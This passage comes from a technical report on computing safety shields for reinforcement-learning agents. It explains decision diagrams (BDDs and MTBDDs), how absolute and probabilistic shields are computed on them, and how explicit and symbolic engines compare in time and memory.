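In another example, a satellite has to avoid obstacles while circling a central point. Describing its position by angle and distance from the centre reduced the grid from 176,400 boxes to 27,300 and the computing time from 161 seconds to 10. It also made the shield less restrictive near the centre, where the original grid had wrongly closed off a large area. An agent trained with the original shield reached an average of 0.79 targets, compared with 1.12 for one with no shield and 1.50 for one with the new shield.

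Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes for these comparisons by eye so that the old and new shields looked similar, but each shield in a pair allows some actions that the other blocks. This mismatch hardly matters when the number of boxes falls by a factor of 800, but it makes smaller savings harder to interpret.

A shield computed in the new coordinates is provably safe in the original ones too, provided that the program has found every box the system can reach from each box. In the experiments, the program simulated only a sample of points from each box, so it could have missed a rare transition. A method that rules this out took 41 hours on the original grid for the ball, compared with 19 minutes for sampling. The shields guarantee safety only at the moments when the agent can act, which for the ball means every tenth of a second.

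Someone also has to find suitable coordinates. Brorholt and colleagues derived them from physics for the ball and the satellite, but they knew of no useful quantity that stays constant for the third example, a pole balanced on a moving cart. They instead computed a rough shield covering only three steps ahead, fitted a curve to its boundary and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This reduced the grid from 900 boxes to 400.

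All three shields have just two coordinates. The cart and pole together have four, but the safety property concerns only the pole, so Brorholt and colleagues left out the cart's position and speed. With 30 intervals per variable, this alone reduced the grid from 810,000 boxes to 900, which is much more than the change of coordinates saved. Better coordinates reduce the number of intervals each variable needs, but every additional variable still multiplies the number of boxes. (Converting a finished shield to a decision tree makes it smaller, but only after the program has computed it on the full grid.)

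### Environments that defeat all four methods

Suppose ten robots share an open warehouse floor, choose a new direction at every step and swerve to avoid one another. A collision can involve any of them, so the model has to include all ten positions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a realistic model of such a case may be very large even when it contains only the features that matter for safety.

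A short horizon doesn't help much either. In five steps, a robot that can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put can reach any of 61 cells. Three robots can therefore reach about 227,000 combinations of positions, which is easy to handle, but ten can reach about 7 × 10^17. An online shield would also have no time to compute anything, because the robots decide at every step.

Splitting the model by robot would miss the most serious danger, that avoiding one robot means hitting another. Splitting it by area leaves too many combinations in each part, since all ten robots can gather in the same corner. If the robots had to stay in separate lanes, they would no longer share an open floor. Changing the coordinates still leaves 20 of them, and no obvious quantity stays constant while the robots swerve.

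Explicit-state methods fail here because many variables affect safety and all of them interact. They fail even if all ten robots follow one simple rule that a short PRISM file could describe.

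## How do decision diagrams store states and probabilities?

A PRISM file for ten robots can be short because it gives each rule only once. A decision diagram saves memory in a similar way. Where many states lead to the same results, it stores what they share once, so its size depends on the number of different cases rather than the number of states in each.

### From a table to a diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a yes/no function of bits, so each state first needs a binary code. A variable with N possible values takes log₂ N bits, rounded up. Suppose two vehicles, A and B, share a road with four cells, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. Two bits, a₁ and a₂, give the position of A, and b₁ and b₂ give the position of B. A BDD stores a set of states as the function that is "yes" for the states in the set and "no" for all others. For the set "both vehicles are in the same cell",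 the function is "yes" when a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂.

The most direct way to draw this function is a decision tree. The top node tests a₁ and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. Both branches lead to nodes that test b₁, and the next two levels test a₂ and b₂. The tree has 15 test nodes and 16 leaves, one for each joint state, so it is no smaller than a table.

Bryant, in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary-Decision Diagrams* (1992), gives three rules that shrink such a tree without changing the function:

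- Merge all leaves that have the same label.
- Merge two nodes if they test the same bit and their branches lead to the same places.
- Remove a node if both its branches lead to the same place, because the test makes no difference.

In the example, eight nodes test b₂. Four of them lie below a point where a₁ and b₁ already differ, so both their branches lead to "no" and the nodes disappear. The other four form two identical pairs, which leaves two nodes. One level up, two of the four nodes that test a₂ now lead only to "no" and disappear, and the other two merge. Six test nodes and two leaves remain:

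| Node | Bit | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | node 2 | node 3 |
| 2 | b₁ | node 4 | no |
| 3 | b₁ | no | node 4 |
| 4 | a₂ | node 5 | node 6 |
| 5 | b₂ | yes | no |
| 6 | b₂ | no | yes |

If both vehicles are in cell 10, a lookup visits nodes 1, 3, 4 and 5 and ends at "yes". A lookup never takes more steps than there are bits.

Bryant proved in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) that once the order of the bits is fixed, every function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. Two fully reduced diagrams therefore represent the same set only if they match node for node. This makes it easy to tell when a computation that keeps adding states to a set has stopped finding new ones.

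### Working on sets without listing them

With 20 bits, the full tree would have about a million leaves, so programs never build it. Instead, they build small diagrams for simple conditions and combine them. The condition a₁ = b₁ takes three test nodes and two leaves, and so does a₂ = b₂. Joining them with "and" gives the table above.

Bryant's Apply algorithm combines two diagrams using a given operation. It starts at both top nodes and follows the same bit values through both diagrams, so each step handles a pair of nodes, one from each diagram. When both nodes are leaves, it applies the operation to their labels. It saves the result for every pair, so it never works through the same pair twice. The number of pairs is at most the product of the two diagrams' sizes, and each pair adds at most one node to the result.

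Apply combines two decision diagrams in at most as many steps as the product of their node counts, regardless of how many states they represent. Suppose two vehicles, A and B, move on a 32 by 32 grid, with ten bits for each position. The set of states in which they share a cell contains 1,024 of the 1,048,576 joint states, and its diagram can have as few as 32 nodes. The set in which A is in the left half contains 524,288 states, but its diagram has only three nodes, one to test the highest bit of A's column and two for the results true and false. Apply therefore needs at most 32 × 3 = 96 steps to find the states in both sets.

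Other operations take even less computation. Swapping the two leaves turns a set into its complement, and one pass over a diagram counts the states in the set. Listing the states one by one would take as much work as the explicit method, since a single "yes" leaf can represent the set of all states.

Operations on decision diagrams take little time and memory only while the diagrams stay small. Bryant gives an example in which combining two diagrams produces a third with half as many nodes as the product of their node counts. A long series of operations can therefore fill the memory even if all the initial diagrams were tiny.

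### Why the order of the bits matters

The example tested the bits in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, alternating between the vehicles. With n bits per position, this interleaved order needs three test nodes for each pair of bits: one for A's bit, and one for B's bit for each value of A's bit. If the bits differ, the diagram leads straight to "no". If they match, it goes on to the next pair in the same way whether both bits were 0 or both were 1. Including the two leaves, the diagram has 3n + 2 nodes.

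Now suppose the diagram tests all of A's bits before any of B's. After A's bits are tested, each of A's 2ⁿ positions needs its own node, because each requires a different position of B. A's bits therefore form a complete tree with 2ⁿ − 1 test nodes, followed by 2ⁿ nodes that test b₁. Once a bit of B matches, the corresponding bit of A no longer matters, so each later level has half as many nodes as the one before, down to two at the last. B's bits take 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 nodes, and the whole diagram has 3 · 2ⁿ − 1, including the two terminal nodes. Katoen's lecture slides, *Advanced model checking*, give the same two formulas.

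| Bits per position | Joint states | States in the set | Nodes, interleaved | Nodes, all of A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 11 | 23 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 32 | 3,071 |

With ten bits and the bad variable order, the diagram has three times as many nodes as the set has states, so a plain list of the states would be shorter.

Bryant compares a diagram to a machine that reads the bits one at a time and must store enough to give the right answer at the end. If the machine must store m bits halfway through, the diagram needs at least 2ᵐ different nodes from which to continue. Some rules need little memory whatever order the bits are read in. For example, to check whether at least three of ten doors are open, the machine only has to count to three. The diagram for this rule covers all 1,024 combinations of open and closed doors with 26 nodes, whatever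 the order of the doors.

His own experiments used arithmetic circuits, not shields, but they show the same effect. For a 64-bit circuit with about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, the largest diagram had 2,897 nodes when he interleaved the bits of the two input numbers. When he put all the bits of one number first, the diagrams grew exponentially with the number of bits.

### Adding probabilities

A multi-terminal BDD (MTBDD) works like a BDD, except that its leaves carry numbers. It can store any function that assigns a number to a combination of bits, including the transition probabilities of an MDP. The diagram for an MDP uses k bits for the current state, k for the next state and l for the action, or 2k + l in total. *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to stochastic games by adding a few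 bits that identify the player who controls the current state.

Each transition in the model from the first section can be encoded in five bits: two for the current state, one for the action and two for the next state. The states "far", "near" and "crash" have the codes 00, 01 and 10. "Crash" needs no transitions because its risk is always 1.

| Current state | Action | Next state | Probability |
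|---|---|---|---|
| far (00) | wait (0) | far (00) | 1 |
| far (00) | go (1) | near (01) | 1 |
| near (01) | back (0) | far (00) | 0.95 |
| near (01) | back (0) | crash (10) | 0.05 |
| near (01) | stay (1) | near (01) | 0.8 |
| near (01) | stay (1) | crash (10) | 0.2 |

Every other combination has probability 0. Kwiatkowska and colleagues test the action bits first and then interleave the bits of the current and the next state. In that order, the diagram for this model has 15 test nodes and six leaves, which is more than the six rows of the table. The diagram is larger because the model is too small and irregular to have repeated parts that could share nodes.

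Sharing helps when most of the state stays the same from one step to the next. The condition "this vehicle doesn't move" means that its next position equals its current one. This is the same-cell function with the bits of the next position in place of the second vehicle's, which is one reason current and next bits are usually interleaved. On the 20 by 20 grid with two other vehicles, the matrix repeated the rule for slipping on one cell 160,000 times. With five bits each for row and column, the condition that neither of the other vehicles moves takes 60 test nodes. If those bits come first in the order, the diagram stores the slipping rule once, below them.

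The size of a decision diagram can depend more on the model's regularity than on its number of states. One of the models Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested was a game about a robot in a hallway, with no shield. Its diagram had 1,334 nodes for 25,000 states on a 5 by 5 grid, but 1,234 nodes for 163,840 states on an 8 by 8 grid. This is probably because three bits give eight codes for the rows or columns, all of which the 8 by 8 grid uses, while the 5 by 5 grid leaves three unused.

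An MTBDD has one leaf for each distinct number, so its size also depends on how many distinct probabilities the model has. Suppose ten vehicles move at once and each slips with probability p. The probability of a joint move is a product of ten factors, each p or 1 − p, so only 11 products can occur. If each vehicle has its own slipping probability, there can be 1,024 different products, and the diagram needs a leaf for each. Hahn and Hartmanns warn that MTBDDs provide little compression for models with many distinct probabilities. They add that writing the probabilities in binary and storing the bits in ordinary BDDs doesn't usually help either.

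### Building the diagram from the model file

Kwiatkowska and colleagues build the MTBDD piece by piece, following the structure of the model description, because listing all transitions before compressing them would exhaust memory. A PRISM file groups its variables and rules into modules, often one per vehicle. For example, if a van's column is below 19, a rule might increase the column by 1 with probability 0.9 and leave it unchanged with probability 0.1.

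The condition "column below 19" becomes a small BDD over the bits of the current column. Each of the two outcomes becomes a BDD over the bits of the current and next columns. Bryant's survey shows that a diagram for addition grows only linearly with the number of bits if the bits are interleaved. The program multiplies the BDD for each outcome by that outcome's probability, adds the two results and multiplies the sum by the BDD for the condition. It then adds up the diagrams for all of the van's rules, using the action bits to keep different actions separate.

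To combine the modules, the program multiplies their diagrams if the vehicles move at the same time. If only one vehicle moves, the program multiplies that vehicle's diagram by the condition that all other variables keep their values. Each step uses Apply, so the amount of computation depends on the sizes of the diagrams.

The result also covers states that the system can never reach. To find the reachable ones, the program explores outwards from the initial state as the explicit method does, but it adds the successors of a whole set of states in one operation. The number of rounds therefore equals the number of steps to the farthest state. For a model with a billion states, all within 50 steps of the initial state, about 50 rounds are enough, though a round can be slow if the diagrams become large.

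### What diagrams cannot compress

Choosing a good order is hard in general. Bryant's 1986 paper calls finding the best one coNP-complete, and Salmani and Katoen (2020), in *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking*, call it NP-hard. Both terms imply that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. For 20 bits there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The best exact method mentioned in Katoen's slides, *Advanced model checking*, doesn't try them all but still takes time proportional to 3ⁿ · n² for n bits.

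Programs therefore look for a good order rather than the best one. One common method, sifting, moves a single bit through every place in the order, keeps the place that gives the smallest diagram, and then does the same with the next bit. It can get stuck at an order that no single move improves, although it works well in practice according to the slides. Bryant found that people who understand a problem can usually choose an adequate order, and for his circuits the first order he tried was the best. Someone who models vehicles has similar knowledge because they know which vehicle positions the safety rule compares.

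Some functions need large diagrams under every order. Bryant proved that for any order of the input bits, at least one output bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs a diagram with at least 2ⁿᐟ⁸ nodes. The proof uses the fact that multiplying a number by a power of two shifts its bits. Different shifts match up different pairs of bits, so an order that keeps some pairs close together has to separate others. For any order, some output bit has at least n/8 pairs split between the first and second halves of the order. At the halfway point, the diagram then needs a separate node for each combination of n/8 bits, just as it needed one for each position of A in the bad order for the same-cell set.

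This bound is weak for realistic sizes, since it requires only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers. Actual diagrams are much larger. A lecture handout, *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, gives 40,563,945 nodes for all outputs of a 16-bit multiplier, and each additional bit multiplies that count by 2.86.

A safety rule can involve multiplication, for example if it compares a car's stopping distance, which depends on the square of its speed, with the distance to an obstacle. But shield models tend to use coarse values, such as fifty speed intervals, which fit in six bits. Bryant found that for multipliers of up to eight bits, each output needed at most 5,000 nodes in a variety of variable orders. Multiplication is therefore unlikely to make a typical shield's diagrams too large, and irregular probabilities seem a more serious problem.

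No storage format, including decision diagrams, can compress every set of states. A model with 20 bits has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and therefore 2 to the power of 1,048,576 different sets. There are too few files shorter than 1,048,576 bits to give each set its own file, so most sets can't be stored in much less space than a list with one yes-or-no bit per state. Decision diagrams save space when a few simple rules define the set, as they usually do for sets of unsafe states.

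Even a model with a short description can be hard to solve. If an MDP is described by short rules over on/off variables and the horizon is unbounded, deciding whether a state's minimal risk is at or below a threshold is EXPTIME-complete, a standard result in complexity theory. Every correct algorithm therefore takes exponential time on some models, whatever data structure it uses. This is true even for a threshold of 0, where the problem becomes the two-player game behind absolute shields, because games with short rules can encode any exponential-time computation.

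The ten robots on an open floor fall between these extremes. Suppose each position has ten bits, which gives about 10³⁰ joint states, and a state is unsafe if any two robots share a cell. If the bits of all robots are interleaved, the diagram must track which robots' positions still match after the bits tested so far. For three robots there are five possibilities: all three match, one of the three pairs matches, or none do. For ten robots there are 115,975, and each needs a separate node except the case with no matches. This repeats at several levels, so the diagram has millions of nodes. A computer can hold that many, and Bryant's 1992 survey already described applications with more than a million nodes as routine.

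An eleventh robot would raise the 115,975 possibilities to 678,570. State explosion continues, but each added robot multiplies this part of the diagram by about six and the number of states by 1,024. This calculation covers only the set of unsafe states. The diagram for the transitions could grow much faster, because the robots swerve to avoid one another and their moves therefore depend on each other's positions.

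## How is a shield computed on decision diagrams?

An absolute shield needs only sets of states and actions, which BDDs store directly. A probabilistic shield needs a risk for every state and action, so it is computed on MTBDDs. The steps are nearly the same, but storing the risks can make the diagrams far larger.

### Computing an absolute shield

The program collects the states from which the opponent can force the agent into an unsafe state. It needs a BDD T of the possible transitions, which it gets from the model's MTBDD by changing every leaf above zero to "yes". It also needs a BDD D of the dangerous states found so far, which at first contains only the unsafe states. In each round, the program does the following:

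1. It renames the bits of D from current-state bits to next-state bits, so that D describes where a transition ends.
2. It joins D and T with "and". This keeps the transitions that end in a dangerous state.
3. It removes the next-state bits by existential quantification. To remove a bit, it takes the diagram with that bit set to 0 and the diagram with it set to 1, and joins the two with "or". The result contains every state-action pair that has at least one dangerous outcome.
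4. It removes the action bits by universal quantification, which works the same way but with "and". This leaves the states in which every action has a dangerous outcome.
5. It adds these states to D with "or". If D hasn't changed, it stops.

In symbols, each round replaces D(s) with

D(s) ∨ ∀a ∃s′ (T(s, a, s′) ∧ D(s′))

An action that is unavailable in a state has no transitions, so step 4 would incorrectly count it as safe. The program therefore has to mark each unavailable state-action pair as dangerous before that step.

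In the far/near model, D starts with only "crash". Both actions in "near" can lead to "crash", so step 3 gives the pairs (near, back) and (near, stay), and step 4 gives "near". In the second round, (far, go) also becomes a dangerous pair because it leads to "near". Waiting in "far" is still harmless, so step 4 adds nothing and the program stops.

The shield has to block exactly the pairs from step 3 of the last round, so the program only has to save the diagram of those pairs before step 4 removes the actions. Here the only remaining pair is (far, wait), the same result as before.

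Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues (2015), in *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)*, describe the same method for a related problem, the automatic design of circuits that must never raise an error signal. In their games the environment moves first and the circuit responds, so the quantifiers come in a different order. If an opponent can trap either of two doors, for example, an agent is guaranteed to be safe only if it sees the trap before choosing. Using the order from the circuit games for an agent that moves first would therefore give a shield that allows unsafe actions.

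Most of the five programs in that competition used BDDs, and Jacobs and colleagues list the techniques that made them fast. One technique does the "and" of step 2 and the quantification of step 3 in one pass, so the program never stores the full intermediate diagram. Another replaces T with one small diagram for each state bit, which gives that bit's next value. This requires the next state to be fully determined, so a shield would need extra bits for the opponent's choice of outcome. The programs also changed the order of the bits while running, and programs that never do this are usually not competitive.

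Circuit design and shielding differ only in the last step. The winning region defines a set of acceptable responses for each situation. A circuit designer picks one response from each set, preferably so that the circuit is small, whereas a pre-shield keeps the whole set.

### How the first shields were computed

The first shields were computed at least partly on decision diagrams. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed them in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for hardware designs too complex to verify. One of their examples is a traffic light controller for a highway and a farm road. The shield must prevent both roads from having a green light at once, turn both lights red for an emergency vehicle, and ensure an all-red phase whenever green passes from one road to the other.

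Their program combined the automata for such rules explicitly. It also used explicit storage to track what the correct output may have been when the controller broke a rule. If the controller turns both lights green, the correct output may have been to turn only one of them green, or neither. An automaton with n states can require up to 2ⁿ sets of possibilities, although the traffic light example needed only six. The program then built the final safety game and solved it on BDDs, using CUDD, a library of decision-diagram operations. Researchers call methods that mix explicit and symbolic storage symblicit.

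Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced shields to reinforcement learning, cite the 2015 paper for how they solved their games but don't name a data structure. They probably used BDDs too. Their running times don't show whether they did, because a game as small as the water tank one, which has 602 states, is easy to solve with or without BDDs.

A symbolic Tempest would therefore partly return to an older approach. Bloem and Könighofer co-wrote the 2015 paper and also helped develop Tempest, which lists its states explicitly. But the BDDs of 2015 contained no probabilities, so the numerical part would be new to shielding.

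### Computing the risks

Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an algorithm that computes probabilities in stochastic games entirely on decision diagrams. It also covers MDPs, which are games without an opponent. They describe it for players who want to reach a target. For a shield, the target is the set of unsafe states, so the agent minimizes the probability of reaching them and the opponent maximizes it.

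For an unbounded horizon, the algorithm first finds the states whose risk is exactly 0 or exactly 1. This precomputation depends only on which transitions are possible, so BDDs are enough. The states with risk 0 are those that the absolute computation leaves outside D. In an MDP, a state has risk 1 if no path leads from it to a risk-0 state without passing through an unsafe one. In the example, "far" has risk 0 and "crash" has risk 1, so only the risk of "near" remains to be computed. The algorithm multiplies the transition diagram by the BDD of the states whose risk is still unknown, which removes the transitions from all other states.

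With a finite horizon, the program can still use the risk-0 states, because they are safe for any number of steps. But some risk-1 states may be so far from the unsafe states that their risk within the horizon is small, so only the unsafe states start with the value 1.

Value iteration then updates all the states together, in repeated sweeps. The transition diagram serves as a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each next state. The program multiplies this matrix by the current vector of risks, which is also an MTBDD. To do so, it renames the bits of the vector to next-state bits, multiplies the two diagrams with Apply and adds up the results over all next states. This gives the risk of every action in every state. Taking the minimum over the action bits gives the new risk of each state. These operations closely match those for an absolute shield:

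| Step | Absolute shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Combine with the transitions | and | multiply |
| Remove the next-state bits | or | add |
| Remove the action bits | and | take the minimum |
| Stop | when D no longer changes | when the risks hardly change, or after h sweeps |

In the opponent's states, the program takes the maximum instead. An unavailable action's transitions add up to 0, which would make it look perfectly safe, so the program has to give such actions a risk of 1 before taking the minimum in the agent's states.

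After each sweep, the program resets the risk-1 states to 1 and computes the largest relative change in any state's value. It stops when this change is below a preset limit. With a finite horizon, it counts the sweeps instead. In the example, the first sweep gives "near" a minimal risk of 0.05 and the second doesn't change it, so the program stops.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues chose value iteration because it hardly changes the diagram of the model. Other methods rewrite the model as they solve it, which can make the model irregular and its diagram much larger.

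### Turning the risks into a shield

At the end of their algorithm, Kwiatkowska and colleagues multiply the matrix by the final vector once more, keeping the action bits, and mark every action whose value is approximately equal to the best one in its state. For a shield, these are the least risky actions, which form the fallback set. But a shield must also allow every other action whose risk is at or below the threshold. The following steps derive such a shield by combining the operations of Kwiatkowska and colleagues with Pranger and Könighofer's definition of a shield, a combination that neither paper describes.

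The program again multiplies the transition diagram by the vector of risks, but doesn't take the minimum. For a horizon of h steps, it uses the vector of risks after h − 1 sweeps. It has to use the full transition diagram, not the one reduced by the precomputation. Otherwise "far" would have no transitions, because its risk was already known to be 0. Going from "far" to "near" would then appear to have risk 0, and even the strictest shield would allow it.

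The result is a diagram R(s, a) that gives the risk of each action in each state. The program changes every leaf at or below the threshold t to "allowed" and every other leaf to "blocked", then merges nodes that have become identical. Existential quantification over the action bits gives the states with at least one allowed action. In all other states, the program allows the actions with the lowest risk.

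A single comparison can do both jobs. If V(s) is the minimal risk of state s, an available action is allowed when

R(s, a) ≤ max(t, V(s))

If some action meets the threshold, V(s) is at most t and the rule is the ordinary threshold test. If no action does, the rule allows only the actions whose risk equals V(s). The relative threshold of Jansen and colleagues also takes one comparison, c · R(s, a) ≤ V(s). In practice, both rules need a small tolerance because rounding can make equal risks look different.

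In the example, no shielding decision is needed in "crash", so the program can fill in any values for that state's entries. This makes the first state bit irrelevant. R then needs three test nodes and three leaves, for the risks 0, 0.05 and 0.24. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield has two test nodes, one for the second state bit and one for the action. In "far" it allows both actions without testing the action bit, and in "near" it allows only going back.

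With a threshold of 0.01, only waiting in "far" and going back from "near" remain. Both have the action code 0, so the finished shield has a single test node, for the action bit. The small size is partly luck, since different action codes would have given a larger diagram.

Reading an action mask from the diagram during training is easiest if the state bits come first, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues move the action bits below them. The program follows the bits of the current state down to a small diagram that contains only action bits, then looks up each action there. With three vehicles on a 32 by 32 grid and four actions, this takes at most 38 steps, 30 for the state and two for each action, which is negligible compared with the time needed to run a neural network.

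A post-shield that replaces unsafe actions with the least risky one can look it up in the diagram of least risky actions. An engineer who wants to change the threshold later has to keep R. If R is too large, the program could store only each state's minimal risk and compute each action's risk during training from the model's probabilities. With four actions and three successors each, that takes 12 lookups per decision.

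### Why the risks may not compress

The transition diagram stays the same throughout value iteration, but the risk diagram changes with every sweep. Each sweep multiplies and adds numbers, which usually produces new ones, and each new number needs its own leaf. The risk diagram can therefore grow very large even if the model is compact.

Hahn and Hartmanns show this with a model of a computer joining a network of 32 others. The computer picks one of 256 addresses at random, so the address is taken with probability 1/8. It then checks four times whether another computer uses the address, and each check misses a conflict with probability 0.2. If a check finds a conflict, the computer starts again with a new address. The model has seven states: "start", one for each number of checks left, "ok" for a unique address and "error" for a duplicate. Each sweep uses the same arithmetic as in a shield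 computation apart from the minimum, although this model has no actions and is not a shield model.

Hahn and Hartmanns list the probabilities of reaching "ok" after five sweeps. Working through the earlier sweeps gives the rest of this table:

| Sweep | start | 4 left | 3 left | 2 left | 1 left | ok | error | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
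| 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.9625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.99225 | 0.9716 | 0.966 | 0.938 | 0.784 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Each sweep adds one distinct value until every state has its own. The diagram then needs seven leaves and at least six test nodes, while a plain list needs only seven numbers. With 100 checks instead of four, the model would still have only five distinct transition probabilities, but its 103 states would have 103 distinct values in exact arithmetic.

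On the 20 by 20 grid with two other vehicles, a diagram built the same way would need about 128 million nodes if each of the 64 million states had its own risk. At an assumed 32 bytes per node, that is 4.1 GB, eight times as much as a plain list of the risks would take.

A short horizon keeps down the number of distinct risks in a shield, because all states too far from danger to reach it within the horizon have risk 0 and share one leaf. This helps much less when danger is rarely more than a few steps away. Neither Hahn and Hartmanns nor Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested shields, so their results don't show how many distinct risks a typical shield model has.

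The finished shield's diagram may be small even if the diagram of the risks is large, because applying the threshold reduces any number of leaves to two. The program needs the most memory before it applies the threshold, so it can run out while computing a shield that would easily fit. Absolute shields avoid this problem because their computation never involves numbers. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' results on stochastic games are consistent with this, since the precomputation was always faster on diagrams, while value iteration was usually faster with explicit storage.

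By default, PRISM uses its hybrid engine, which avoids large value diagrams by storing the model in an MTBDD and the values in ordinary arrays. According to Hahn and Hartmanns, PRISM's fully symbolic engine solves only certain large, highly structured models in reasonable time. But the hybrid engine's arrays need an entry for every state, so they still take about 410 GB on the grid with three other vehicles.

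### What existing tools offer

PRISM and Storm both have symbolic engines for MDPs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues added one for turn-based stochastic games to PRISM-games, using the same CUDD library as the 2015 shield program. None of these engines produces a shield by itself, and according to Pranger and Könighofer, neither PRISM nor PRISM-games can export sets of allowed actions.

Tempest does export them, but only for explicit-state models. *TEMPEST* shows a table of allowed actions for a pre-shield and another table for a post-shield. The post-shield table gives the action to execute for each state and each action the agent might propose.

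| Tool | Symbolic solving | Export for shields |
|---|---|---|
| Shield program of 2015 | absolute safety only | a circuit that corrects outputs |
| PRISM | MDPs | no sets of allowed actions |
| PRISM-games | turn-based stochastic games | no sets of allowed actions |
| Storm | MDPs | through Tempest, explicit-state only |
| Tempest | none | all allowed actions |

An engineer who wants a symbolic probabilistic shield would therefore have to modify one of these tools. PRISM-games already has most of the necessary operations, but its last step would have to compare the risks with a threshold as well as with the minimum, and use the full transition diagram. The engineer would also need to write a function that exports the shield as a diagram and a small program that reads it during training. Exporting the shield as a list, as Tempest does, would create an entry for every state and undo the compression.

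## How do explicit and symbolic methods compare in time and memory?

Whether a tool is worth modifying depends on how much time and memory decision diagrams save in practice. The most relevant measurements come from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, who solved the same stochastic games in PRISM-games with both explicit and symbolic storage. Computing a shield against an adversary requires solving games of this kind. However, their games came from general model checking, and they didn't compute any shields.

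### The same games solved both ways

The experiments covered six families of games, each in several sizes, with 16 GB of memory for Java. Two of the families resemble models for shields. In one, an intruder and an observer move around a grid, and in the other, a robot must navigate safely alongside a human. The other four involve a robot in a hallway, a dice game, investors in a futures market, and the scheduling of tasks on processors that can fail.

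The table shows the largest version of each game that both engines finished. Each cell gives the symbolic result first and the explicit one second.

| Game | States | Building (s) | Graph analysis (s) | Value iteration (s) | Strategy (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 136,795 | 0.09 / 1.5 | 0.6 / 5.3 | 0.5 / 2.6 | 0.1 / 0.5 |
| Hallway | 400,000 | 0.07 / 6.7 | 0.6 / 6.9 | – | – |
| Observer | 1,436,404 | 1.0 / 18.8 | 152.7 / 1,145 | 66.7 / 9.2 | 0.7 / 5.5 |
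| Investors | 4,058,751 | 0.1 / 48.5 | 0.1 / 83.8 | 16.0 / 169.8 | 0.3 / 15.5 |
| Navigation | 8,732,493 | 2.7 / 10,010 | 48.8 / 313.8 | 12.0 / 7.6 | 4.6 / 33.3 |
| Task graph | 9,623,138 | 4.6 / 169.2 | 7.8 / 660.2 | 6,624 / 1,268 | – |

(The hallway question needs no value iteration, and the symbolic engine could not yet produce strategies for the hallway and task-graph questions.)

The symbolic engine built every model faster than the explicit engine, by a factor of between 8 and about 3,700. It built the largest navigation game, which has 17,052,941 states, in 4.8 seconds and stored it as a diagram with 118,262 nodes. At 32 bytes per node, the diagram takes less than 4 MB. The explicit engine ran out of memory on this game after using 16 GB, which is about 940 bytes per state, roughly four times the 240 bytes estimated earlier for the grid.

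In the largest version of the investor game, adding a third investor multiplies the number of states by about seven, from 2.0 million to 14.6 million, but the diagram grows only from 22,191 nodes to 23,779. The third investor adds the same 1,588 nodes in all three sizes of the game. A shield for many vehicles would need its diagram to grow this slowly as vehicles are added, but a model of vehicles that swerve to avoid one another probably won't compress as well.

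Small models benefit much less. The smallest dice game has 5,755 states and needs 1,717 nodes, or one node for about three states.

Graph analysis, which finds the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, was also faster on decision diagrams in every case, by a factor of 2 to several hundred.

The explicit engine was usually faster at value iteration, because new values keep adding leaves to the symbolic engine's decision diagrams. Of the 23 cases that both engines completed, the explicit engine was faster in 15, the symbolic engine was faster in 7, and one was a tie. When the symbolic engine was slower, it took between 1.6 and 8 times as long. It was faster only in the dice and investor games.

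The absolute difference is greatest for the largest task-graph model, which took nearly two hours with decision diagrams and 21 minutes with explicit storage. But that computation was for the average time the tasks take, which no shield has to compute. In the games where the computation was for a probability, the symbolic engine was never more than about 70 seconds slower in value iteration.

Which method is faster overall therefore depends on which stage takes longest. For the navigation game in the table, the stages took 65 seconds in total with diagrams and almost three hours with explicit storage. For the task-graph model, they took 6,641 seconds with diagrams and 2,103 seconds with explicit storage.

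### The size of the result

The symbolic strategies took less memory in every case except the smallest dice game, where both took 0.02 MB. For the investor game in the table, the explicit strategy took about 50 times as much memory as the symbolic one.

That factor would be smaller for a shield. The explicit strategies all take four bytes per state, which suggests that the program stores one action number per state. A shield with four actions and a fixed threshold needs only one bit per action in each state, so an explicit table for the same game could fit in about 2 MB. The symbolic strategy would be about a seventh of that size. It already records every optimal action in a state, so its format is close to a pre-shield's.

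Research on continuous systems also suggests that finished shields compress well. According to *Uppaal Coshy*, many neighbouring grid cells allow the same actions. Brorholt and colleagues converted their shields from tables to decision trees, which had 10 to 100 times fewer nodes than the tables had cells. BDDs differ from decision trees, but they also save space when large regions of the state space allow the same actions.

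All these figures are for finished strategies and shields. Kwiatkowska and colleagues don't report how large the probability diagrams get during value iteration, when memory use is likely to peak.

### Does the gap survive a faster explicit program?

Kwiatkowska and colleagues caution that their explicit model builder, written in Java, is not extensively optimised, but they still consider the difference clear. Tempest could be used to test this because it also stores states explicitly but is written in C++, which usually runs faster.

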